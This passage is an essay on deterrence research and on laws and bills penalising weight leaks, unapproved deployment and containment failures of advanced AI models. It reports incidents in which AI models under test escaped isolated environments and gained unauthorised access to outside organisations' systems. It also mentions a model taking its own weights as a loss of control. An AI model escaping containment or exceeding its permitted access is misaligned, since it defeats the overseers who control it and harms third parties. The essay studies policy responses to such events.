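# What deterrence research predicts about sanctions for leaking or deploying dangerous AI models

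## The three acts and how deterrence is meant to work

Deterrence means preventing wrongdoing by threatening punishment. Philosophers have theorised about it since the eighteenth century, and economists and criminologists have tried to measure it since the 1960s, mostly for ordinary crimes such as burglary and robbery. Lawmakers now want to use it on a much smaller and more unusual group, the people and companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Under various laws and bills, they could face fines, prison or the dissolution of the company if they release a dangerous model, put one into use without approval or fail to keep one contained.

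The question has become more pressing because developers now hold finished models back. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, Astra 6.1, after it fell short of the company's safety standards in internal tests, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A withheld model still exists as files on the company's servers, where some employees can access them.

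### The acts and who commits them

Those files contain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should share advanced AI, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it weighs different parts of its input. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

Unauthorized weight release means giving a model's weights to outsiders or the public without the developer's permission or against the law. The clearest example is an engineer who copies an unreleased model to a private drive and posts it on a file-sharing network. Publishing weights can be legitimate, and developers routinely release their own, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. A developer's decision to publish counts as unauthorized release only where a law forbids it.

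Unsanctioned deployment means putting a model into use, inside or outside the company, without the approval that law or company rules require. Microsoft reportedly did this in 2022, when it tested GPT-4 on Indian users of its Bing search engine without clearance from the joint Deployment Safety Board it had set up with OpenAI, and against OpenAI's advice. The claim comes from Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Microsoft says the board reviews powerful models before their first release or later deployment, and lists GPT-4 among those reviewed, so the dispute is about timing. No law yet required such a review, so the two companies decided what consequences, if any, would follow from skipping it.

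A containment breach is an act or failure by a company or its staff that lets a model under test reach systems it was meant to be kept out of. Two developers disclosed such breaches in July 2026. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests were hacking exercises against fictional targets. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding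 between Anthropic and its testing contractor had left the connection open.

Nobody at either company seems to have wanted these breaches. A penalty can deter an engineer from choosing to leak weights, but misunderstanding a contractor isn't a choice. For breaches of this kind, a penalty has to deter carelessness by influencing earlier decisions, such as whether to spend a day checking every network path before a test starts, or whether to pay somebody to watch the logs while it runs. Anthropic lists both among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely.

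The likely offender also differs from act to act. One insider, meaning an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access, may be able to release weights alone. Deployment to the public normally takes a team and senior approval, though a single engineer could connect an unapproved model to an internal tool. Containment can fail because one person makes a mistake or because an executive cut a budget the year before. Sometimes the company is the only sensible defendant. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI, but no individual employee, of releasing models without risk assessments the company had committed to publish, possibly in breach of California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

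### Why punishment comes too late for a weight release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, limit how fast people query the model, cut off an abusive customer, improve the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the company loses all of these controls over any copy that somebody downloads. The new holder can strip out safety features, build the model into other software and pass the result on without the developer knowing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. A court can order a website to take the files down, but anyone who saved them can post them again.

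An irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreversible harm. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise to run, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) expects the danger from them to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. Leaked weights also lose value as openly published models catch up with closed ones, which happens within months according to *Beyond the Binary*. Part of the damage from a leak is therefore the head start it gives. But those months may be critical, and Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to an emergency.

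The harm from the other two acts is easier to repair. A developer can withdraw a model it deployed without approval if it kept the weights private. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real machines had downloaded and run it, though their owners can at least change their passwords.

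Punishment can prevent harm in several ways, but most of them do little after a weight release. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the research by one of the field's leading criminologists, distinguishes three. Incapacitation prevents crimes by physically isolating the offender, as when a burglar in prison cannot break into houses. Specific deterrence is the effect of having been punished on what that person does later. General deterrence is the effect of the threat of punishment on people who have not been punished. A leaker loses access to the company's systems by the day of dismissal, so imprisonment prevents little further leaking unless the leaker has kept a copy of another model. Specific deterrence has little effect for the same reason. Punishment therefore works mainly through general deterrence, by influencing people who still have access.

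Cesare Beccaria, the Milanese jurist whose 1764 treatise founded deterrence theory, reached a similar view about crime in general. In the extract that the National Constitution Center reprints, he asks whether a tortured prisoner's groans can "reverse the crime he has committed", and concludes that the purpose of punishment is to prevent others from doing the same.

### The offender's calculation

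In *Essay on Crimes and Punishments*, Beccaria argued that punishment should harm offenders more than they expect to gain from the crime, taking into account how certain the punishment is. He called any severity beyond that superfluous and tyrannical. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the theory's other founder, developed this comparison into a set of rules, including one that less certain punishments must be more severe.

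The modern version comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 and reprinted in 1974, does away with special theories of the criminal mind. People offend when the expected benefit to them exceeds what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. In symbols, a person commits the offence if

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y) > U₀

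Here p is the probability of conviction. Y is the gain from the offence, which Becker counts as money plus "psychic" income, so it includes the satisfaction of acting on principle as well as a buyer's payment. The punishment, f, is expressed as the sum of money whose loss would hurt equally. U is the person's utility function, which turns an outcome into a quantity of satisfaction, and U₀ (a label added here) is the satisfaction from the best alternative, such as keeping the job and leaving the files alone. The first term covers an offender who is convicted and ends up with Y minus f. The second covers one who gets away with it and keeps all of Y.

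Raising p or f lowers the left-hand side, so either should reduce offending. Raising U₀ should also reduce offending, and it does not require a change in the law. An engineer with a well-paid job and a good reputation has more to lose than one who has just been given notice.

It is harder to decide whether to raise the probability of a sanction or its size. Suppose someone who leaks model weights faces a 5% chance of 20 years in prison under one law and a 50% chance of 2 years under another. The expected sanction, probability multiplied by size, is one year under both. Whether the laws deter equally depends on how the burden of a sentence grows with its length, which the formula doesn't specify. The table shows three possibilities, where L is the sentence length in years. The figures are in arbitrary units and can be compared only within a row.

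| How the burden of L years grows | 5% chance of 20 years | 50% chance of 2 years | Stronger threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In step with L: every year hurts the same | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| As L squared: later years hurt more | 20.00 | 2.00 | 20 years |
| As the square root of L: later years hurt less | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2 years |

Economists call the person in the top row risk neutral, the person in the middle row risk averse and the person in the bottom row risk preferring. Becker proved in general that a 1% rise in p deters a risk-preferring person more than a 1% rise in f does, a risk-averse person less, and a risk-neutral person equally. The proof uses only the shape of the utility curve U. The effect of a rise in p is proportional to the curve's average slope between Y − f and Y, while the effect of a rise in f is proportional to its slope at Y − f. The average slope is larger than the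 slope at Y − f if the curve gets steeper as income rises (risk preferring), and smaller if the curve flattens (risk averse).

So a legislature cannot decide from the theory alone whether to lengthen sentences or raise the chance of catching offenders. But the theory does show why long sentences are tempting. *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* (Durlauf and Nagin 2009) explains that if offenders are risk averse, a small chance of a very long sentence is both the cheapest policy and the strongest deterrent for a fixed expected sentence, because detection costs money. Writing "20 years" into a bill costs almost nothing at the time, while raising the chance of conviction from 5% to 50% would mean paying for access logs, investigators and probably inspectors.

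Becker did not think offenders were like this. Judges and others with experience of the courts commonly believed that the chance of conviction affects crime more than the size of the punishment. Becker pointed out that, if they are right, offenders on balance must like risk. That inference depends on the formula being complete, which it may not be.

### What else enters the calculation

Researchers usually discuss three aspects of punishment. Certainty is the probability that an offender is caught and punished, severity is the size of the punishment, and celerity is how soon it follows the offence. Beccaria called for punishment to be speedy, among other things, in the closing sentence of his treatise, which Harcourt (2013) quotes in *Beccaria’s On Crimes and Punishments*. Researchers have studied celerity the least. Nagin points out that its effect is unclear even in theory, because anyone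 would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison might reasonably want to get it over with.

The certainty of punishment, p, is the product of the probabilities that somebody notices the offence, that investigators trace it to a person, that a prosecutor brings charges and that a court convicts. If each step succeeded 60% of the time, about 13% of offenders would be convicted. Nagin adds that the steps may not matter equally, because some of the consequences start long before a verdict.

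Many of those early costs are informal sanctions, imposed by people rather than the law, such as shame, dismissal, and the loss of friends or a career. They can exceed the legal penalty, and they tend to follow from being caught, whatever the sentence. In the worked example, suppose exposure would also end the career of a risk-neutral researcher, who would find that as bad as three years in prison. The expected penalty under the 5% threat is then 5% of 23 years, or 1.15 years, while under the 50% threat it is 50% of 5 years, or 2.5 years. The more certain threat is now more than twice as strong a deterrent, even though the researcher has no preference for risk.

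Deterrence depends on perceived risk, which is what the would-be offender believes about the certainty and severity of punishment. Logging every large file transfer won't deter an engineer who doesn't know about the logs, although they may well help to convict the engineer afterwards. An engineer who wrongly believes that every copy of the weights carries a hidden mark identifying them may still be deterred.

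### Evidence borrowed from other offences

No study has measured whether the threat of punishment reduces any of the three acts. The closest recent work covers other behaviour. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) proves that finite penalties can completely deter idealised firms from imitating a competitor's model by training on its outputs, if the chance of detection rises with the amount they copy. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports observed behaviour, but the offenders were AI agents in a simulated society. In one experiment, a single agent that had been instructed to create conflict received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. This finding has little bearing on how a human engineer with a livelihood to lose would respond to the threat of punishment.

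Every prediction about AI developers is therefore carried over from other offences, and the fit is imperfect. Burglary is common enough that researchers can count cases before and after a change in the law and look for a fall in the rate. For weight releases, a fall in the rate may not be enough. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 people had access to a dangerous model and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. A penalty that halved each person's chance of leaking would be a great success by the standards of criminology, but the chance of at least one leak would still be about 39%.

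## Penalties in law and in proposed bills

Most penalties that lawmakers have written for AI apply to companies. An engineer who copies model weights faces a greater risk from older laws on trade secrets and exports than from AI-specific ones. The longest prison term written specifically for AI is in a bill that is unlikely to pass.

Five bills before Congress would add new penalties. None has become law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. The oldest is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The House's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, H.R. 8283, has gone further. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 on April 22, 2026, a week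 after the bill was introduced, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates from June. Moran also co-sponsors Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced on July 23. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described that bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

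California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

| Measure | Act it punishes | Who is liable | Maximum penalty | Mental state required | How violations would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned system; breaking the pause | Individuals and companies | Criminal: 20 years in prison; dissolution for companies | Recklessness is enough | Plans filed in advance; monitoring by a new department |
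| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Deploying an advanced model without taking part in federal testing | Developers | Fine of at least $1 million a day, with no ceiling | None stated | Federal tests; requests for code and weights |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Lacking a shutdown capability; not reporting an incident; defying a shutdown order | Companies earning $500 million a year or more from the model | Civil: $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | None | Company reports within 15 days; audits and inspections |
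| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Not reporting weight theft, loss of control and other listed events | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates | Civil: $2 million per violation, each day counting separately | Duty starts when the developer knows or reasonably believes the event occurred | Company reports within 7 days; subpoenas |
| H.R. 8283 (bill, as introduced) | Extracting a closed model's capabilities by querying it | Foreign entities, and anyone who deals with them once sanctioned | Asset freeze; 20 years and $1 million for breaking the freeze | Wilfulness, for the prison term | Government assessments; tips from developers |
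| SB 53 (California) | Breaking transparency duties or the company's own safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Civil: $1 million per violation | None stated | Published documents; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Civil: $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None stated | Published documents; incident reports within 72 hours |
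| EU AI Act | Breaching duties on general-purpose models; refusing information or access | Providers of the models | Administrative: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence | Incident reports; evaluations by the Commission |

### The superintelligence ban

The Sanders-Casar bill is the only measure in the table that would imprison people for deploying an AI model. It would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans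 before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The approval requirement would give unsanctioned deployment a definite meaning in federal law.

The ban is broader than its title suggests. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, and that internal use counts as deployment. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors say that today's models can automate research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading developers already have.

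Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so an executive could be guilty without intending to build a banned system. People who cut corners, including on containment, could therefore face criminal penalties. The bill does not seem to make a containment breach an offence in itself, but another of the six traits is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A model that hacked its way out of a test would have shown that ability, and the company would then be breaking the law by keeping the model.

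The ban on possession could also apply to releases of model weights. Neither the sponsors' summary nor Reason's account of the text mentions a separate offence of releasing weights. But an engineer with a private copy of a banned model would possess it, as would everyone who downloaded it from the engineer.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's two-page summary of their bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, for companies. It describes these penalties as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The Atomic Energy Act is much harsher. Section 92 forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, or to make, possess or transfer one. Section 222 sets the punishment at 25 years to life in prison, with a fine of up to $2 million,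 so the minimum sentence is longer than the AI bill's maximum. A different federal statute, on helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, does have a 20-year maximum. The AI bill is stricter in one respect, because recklessness would be enough to violate it, while the nuclear ban requires knowledge.

Leaking model weights is more like leaking bomb designs than building a bomb. Section 224 of the Atomic Energy Act covers leaks of secret nuclear data and grades the punishment by motive. Someone who passes on the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can get life, while someone who only has reason to believe it will be used that way faces up to 10 years. The sponsors' summary of the AI bill lists a single maximum for all individuals.

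### Shutdown orders and incident reports

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face days before Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It defines a "covered incident" as one of four kinds of event "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

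The bill also does not punish the incident itself. One of the thresholds for a covered incident is ten deaths caused by a model's unintended behaviour. Even then, the developer would owe nothing under the bill if it had a working means of shutting the model down, reported the incident within 15 days and obeyed any order that followed. Other laws would deal with the deaths. The bill also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

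The Department of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million for every day that it defied a shutdown order, or $7.3 billion over a year. A company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but must comply in the meantime. Even the ordinary maximum of $2 million a day is serious for the smallest companies covered, because a company earning $500 million a year from its model takes in only about $1.4 million a day.

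None of this applies to an insider who leaks weights. The bill counts a model obtaining its own weights without permission as a loss of control, but not an employee copying the same files.

The Incident Reporting Act does cover the employee's copying, by requiring the developer to report it. Reportable events include theft of weights, attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, evidence that weights have left the company, and near misses in which only luck or a third party prevented an incident. The Act's exemption for testing is narrower than the Kill Switch Act's. It covers only behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit and that does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but presumably not an escape into another company's systems, so it would probably have had to report the July breach.

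The government cannot use a developer's report to penalise the developer, except for breaking the reporting rules. The text does not extend this protection to an employee whom the report identifies as a thief, and the Commerce Department may pass the information to law enforcement.

Both bills count the reporting deadline from when the company learns of the event. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover a breach involving more than 1,000 AI agents. With a similar delay, the government might first hear of a breach about three weeks after it began if Moran's bill were law, or about four weeks after if Lieu's were.

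Among the measures that rely on fines, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to a licence for deployment. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over materials, including weights, on request. Nobody could deploy such a model commercially without complying. According to LegisLetter, the fine would be a minimum, "not less than" $1 million a day. The other fines in the table are maximums, which leave officials free to impose almost nothing.

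### Existing AI laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from transfer by insiders or outsiders, so a developer that ignores its own security procedures could pay up to $1 million even if no weights leak. By contrast, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

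The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, forbade developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to that of California's law. In either state, a company that deploys a dangerous model now breaks the AI law only if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, or fails to follow what it has published.

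The EU's fines rise with a company's turnover. At 3%, a provider with worldwide sales of €20 billion could owe €600 million. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must keep the model adequately secure. According to the Act's preamble, this protection should take account of "accidental model leakage" and "unauthorised releases". The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the security duty falls on the provider, and the Act sets no fine for an employee who breaches it.

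H.R. 8283 targets "model extraction attacks," in which someone queries a closed model, against its owner's rules, to copy its capabilities into another model without access to the weights. As introduced, the bill would have the State Department publish a list of foreign attackers and would let the President freeze their assets. The 20-year prison term is for people who break the freeze, for example by doing business with a sanctioned laboratory. The bill does not make extraction a new crime, and it does not cover an American engineer who leaks weights. Finding the attackers would also take money. In its cost estimate for *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office put the spending needed at $35 million through 2031.

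### What an individual who leaks weights could face

None of the eight measures expressly makes it an offence for an individual to release a model's weights. In the United States, prosecutors would have to rely on general criminal law.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage, 18 U.S.C. 1831 | The person took or passed on a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years and $5 million |
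| Theft of trade secrets, 18 U.S.C. 1832 | The person took or passed on a trade secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years and a fine, normally up to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss |
| Computer fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1030 | The person intentionally entered a computer, or a part of it, without authority and obtained information | 5 years for a typical serious first offence |
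| Export controls, 50 U.S.C. 4819 | The person wilfully exported a controlled item without a licence | 20 years and $1 million |

Economic espionage and trade secret laws work best against an engineer who sells weights to a competitor or a foreign state. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems.

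An engineer who posts weights publicly, on principle and without payment, is a harder case. Theft of trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone economically. A prosecutor could argue that getting a valuable model for free is an economic benefit, and the statute doesn't require the leaker to profit. The defence would reply that the engineer's purpose was political or scientific. A charge of economic espionage would require showing that the engineer knew a foreign government would benefit, which is plausible for a public release but difficult to prove.

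Computer fraud law is weaker still against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money did not violate the statute, because he was entitled to use the database and his purpose did not matter. An engineer with permission to open the weights is in the same position, but a colleague who borrows that engineer's password is not.

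Because the statute requires intent, it also does not cover most containment breaches. Sanders's office described the breaches of summer 2026 as "violating the law", but a criminal case needs a person who meant to enter the other company's computers, and apparently nobody did. None of these four laws covers unsanctioned deployment inside a company unless it also exposes secrets or controlled technology. An engineer who connects an unapproved model to an internal tool therefore risks little more than dismissal.

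Violating export controls carries the longest sentence, up to 20 years, but only if the government has placed controls on the model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The department can still control particular models. Roll Call reports that it placed controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and lifted them the same month. An engineer's exposure to the 20-year sentence could therefore change within weeks. The export regulations also generally exempt published technology and software, and it is unclear whether a leaker can create that exemption by publishing without permission.

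Congress has closed gaps of this kind before. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied the bank's trading software, partly because trade secrets law did not then cover software that the bank used internally and never meant to sell. Congress amended the law later that year, and it should now cover a model that a developer uses to provide a service but never sells. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that computer fraud and trade secrets law is probably still too weak to stop state-backed extraction on an industrial scale.

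### Can the government punish publication?

Publishing weights may count as speech, in which case the First Amendment would limit what any of these laws could punish. Courts have not settled whether it does.

The argument that the First Amendment protects publishing model weights rests on lawsuits over encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to publish encryption software abroad, including on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that source code is expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. The Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in *Junger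 v. Daley* (2000). Defenders of open models argue that weights, like code, convey information that researchers study and build on. On this view, requiring a developer to get federal approval before publishing its own weights is the same kind of licensing.

The opposing argument is that programmers can read source code, but nobody can read billions of weights, which people share so that computers can run them. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued on this basis in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. Such restrictions must serve an important interest and not burden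 substantially more speech than necessary.

The argument from function seems stronger for files that are ready to run, but it favours narrow laws. A ban on publishing models that testers have found able to help build biological weapons would be easier to defend than a ban on all models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, because many of those may be harmless.

Courts have sometimes blocked the publication of even ordinary prose when the danger seemed great enough. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information.

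Punishing insiders raises a smaller constitutional problem. The government can punish an engineer for taking the files, whatever the engineer later does with them, and a confidentiality agreement usually forbids the disclosure as well. Third parties who pass the files on have a better defence. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast a phone call that somebody else had recorded illegally. The Supreme Court held that the host could not be punished, because he had obtained the tape lawfully and was airing a matter of public concern. The person who made the recording could still be punished. A website that reposts leaked weights could cite the case, although a court might well distinguish a working model from news.

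Trade secret law may also stop protecting a model's weights once enough people have them. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that an order against posting secret DVD-unlocking code could be constitutional. The following year a lower court refused to keep the order in place, because the code had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. A popular model could spread just as widely within days. The engineer who took the weights would still be guilty, since they were secret at the time, but the company might have no trade secret left to enforce against anyone else.

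## How much longer sentences and larger fines deter

An engineer who sells a model's weights to a competitor already risks up to 10 years in prison for theft of trade secrets. The 20-year maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill would double that. Researchers have studied increases of this size and larger, mostly among people with criminal records, and have usually found little or no effect on crime.

Researchers often express the effect of longer sentences as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in offending when the sentence rises by 1%. Doubling a sentence would reduce offending by about 7% if the elasticity were −0.1, and by about 38% if it were −0.7.

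### What happened when sentences rose

California's three-strikes law of 1994 brought in one of the largest increases in sentence length. Somebody with two convictions for serious or violent felonies now faced 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied people released from prison that year who had been tried twice for offences that could count as strikes. Some had two strikes, while others had only one because they were convicted of a lesser offence at one trial. Helland and Tabarrok argued that this difference was often due to luck, such as a good lawyer or a weak witness, so a gap in later arrests would show the effect of the threatened sentence. Police arrested the people with two strikes 17–20% less often. In Illinois and New York, which had no comparable law, the same comparison showed no gap.

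This reduction came from the threat of about 22 years in prison for a third strike instead of about 5. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman 2017) therefore calculates an elasticity of only about −0.12. Roodman also reran the analysis on the original data and found two problems. The people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests on average than the comparison group (7.6 against 8.5), so they may already have been less inclined to crime. Almost the whole gap between the groups was also in drug offences. Police arrested the people with two strikes 31% less often for drugs but only 0.3% less often for the major violent and property crimes. Roodman wrote the review for Open Philanthropy, which was funding criminal justice reform at the time, but anyone with the data can check these findings.

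Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, measured how arrests change when people start to face adult sentences. In Florida, adult courts take over from juvenile courts on the day a person turns 18, and the expected sentence for a serious crime more than triples. Lee and McCrary followed 64,073 people whom police had arrested at least once before they were 17, and looked week by week for a sudden drop in arrests at 18. This design is convincing because people hardly change in other ways within a week of their birthday. The odds of arrest fell by 1.8%, which is indistinguishable from no change, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 11%. They conclude that the elasticity of crime with respect to sentence length is no stronger than −0.13 for young offenders.

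The teenagers may well have known that the penalties had changed. Nagin describes a national survey in which young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the adult age in their state. The economist Randi Hjalmarsson, who analysed the survey, found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

The largest effect comes from Italy. In August 2006 the government released about 22,000 people, more than a third of its prisoners, by suspending up to three years of their sentences. Anyone who reoffended within five years and received a new sentence of more than two years would have to serve the suspended time on top of the new one. So two people with the same original sentence could leave prison with different amounts of suspended time, depending on when they had entered. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The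 Deterrent Effects of Prison*, found that each extra month of suspended time cut the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. They put the elasticity at −0.74.

This estimate may be too high because the people with the most suspended time had also spent the least time in prison. If prison makes people more likely to offend, their shorter time there could explain some of the difference. Roodman's best guess is that deterrence still explains much of the difference. The effect also seems to weaken with time, since Lee and McCrary report that the elasticity was about −0.45 after a year.

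The gap between these estimates matters for AI. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with access to a dangerous model, the chance of at least one leak in a year was about 63%. Doubling the sentence would lower that chance to about 60% if the California elasticity applied, and to about 45% if the Italian one did.

Most other evidence is closer to the California results than to the Italian ones. Finland doubled its maximum sentence for drunk driving from two years to four in 1950, and in 1957 raised it to eight for fatal accidents. Accidents and deaths did not obviously fall after either change, according to research that Roodman summarises. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors began to seek much longer sentences for felons caught with guns, and the economists Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect on gun homicides. A study of American cities found that gun robberies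 fell by about 18% within three years of laws that lengthened sentences for using a gun. But when Roodman repeated the study with data from more places, the fall mostly disappeared, and some versions of the analysis showed a rise.

Reviewers of this research reach similar conclusions. The criminologist Travis Pratt and colleagues pooled 40 studies in a 2006 meta-analysis and found that the severity of punishment was at best weakly related to offending. In a 2017 review, the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary found far less evidence that crime responds to severity than that it responds to policing and job opportunities. Durlauf and Nagin wrote that more severe punishment has "at best only a modest deterrent effect". These conclusions are not independent, because several of the reviews rely on the same few studies and McCrary is an author of one of those studies.

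### Where severity does have an effect

These findings do not show that trivial punishments would be enough. Durlauf and Nagin stress that their conclusion is about lengthening existing penalties. Nagin argues that the first months of a possible sentence prevent a good deal of crime, while adding years to an already long sentence prevents little more.

One of Nagin's reasons is an experiment on people who had failed to pay court-ordered fines. David Weisburd and colleagues randomly assigned them to different kinds of enforcement, some of which included the threat of a short jail term. The threat was imminent and very likely to be carried out, and it led many of them to pay, an effect the researchers called "the miracle of the cells".

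Larger fines can also change behaviour. After Israel more than doubled its fine for running a red light in 1996, drivers ran fewer red lights. But an individual who cannot pay the full fine is judgment-proof, so any amount beyond what they own adds nothing to the threat. An engineer with $1 million in savings would hardly fear a $5 million fine more than a $1 million one, except for what a court could take from future earnings.

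If Nagin is right about diminishing returns, lawmakers would deter more by penalising acts that now carry no criminal penalty than by raising the highest penalties. An engineer who connects an unapproved model to an internal tool now risks only dismissal, so a new offence with a maximum of one year in prison would be a large change. Raising the maximum sentence for selling model weights from 10 years to 20 would have a much smaller effect, even though it adds ten times as many years.

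### Why extra years add so little

People care less about the distant future than about the present, and the later years of a long sentence are very distant. Economists model this by discounting. If a person discounts at a rate r, a year in prison that ends t years from now counts as 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of a year today, and the burden of a sentence of L years is the sum

1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r)² + … + 1/(1 + r)ᴸ

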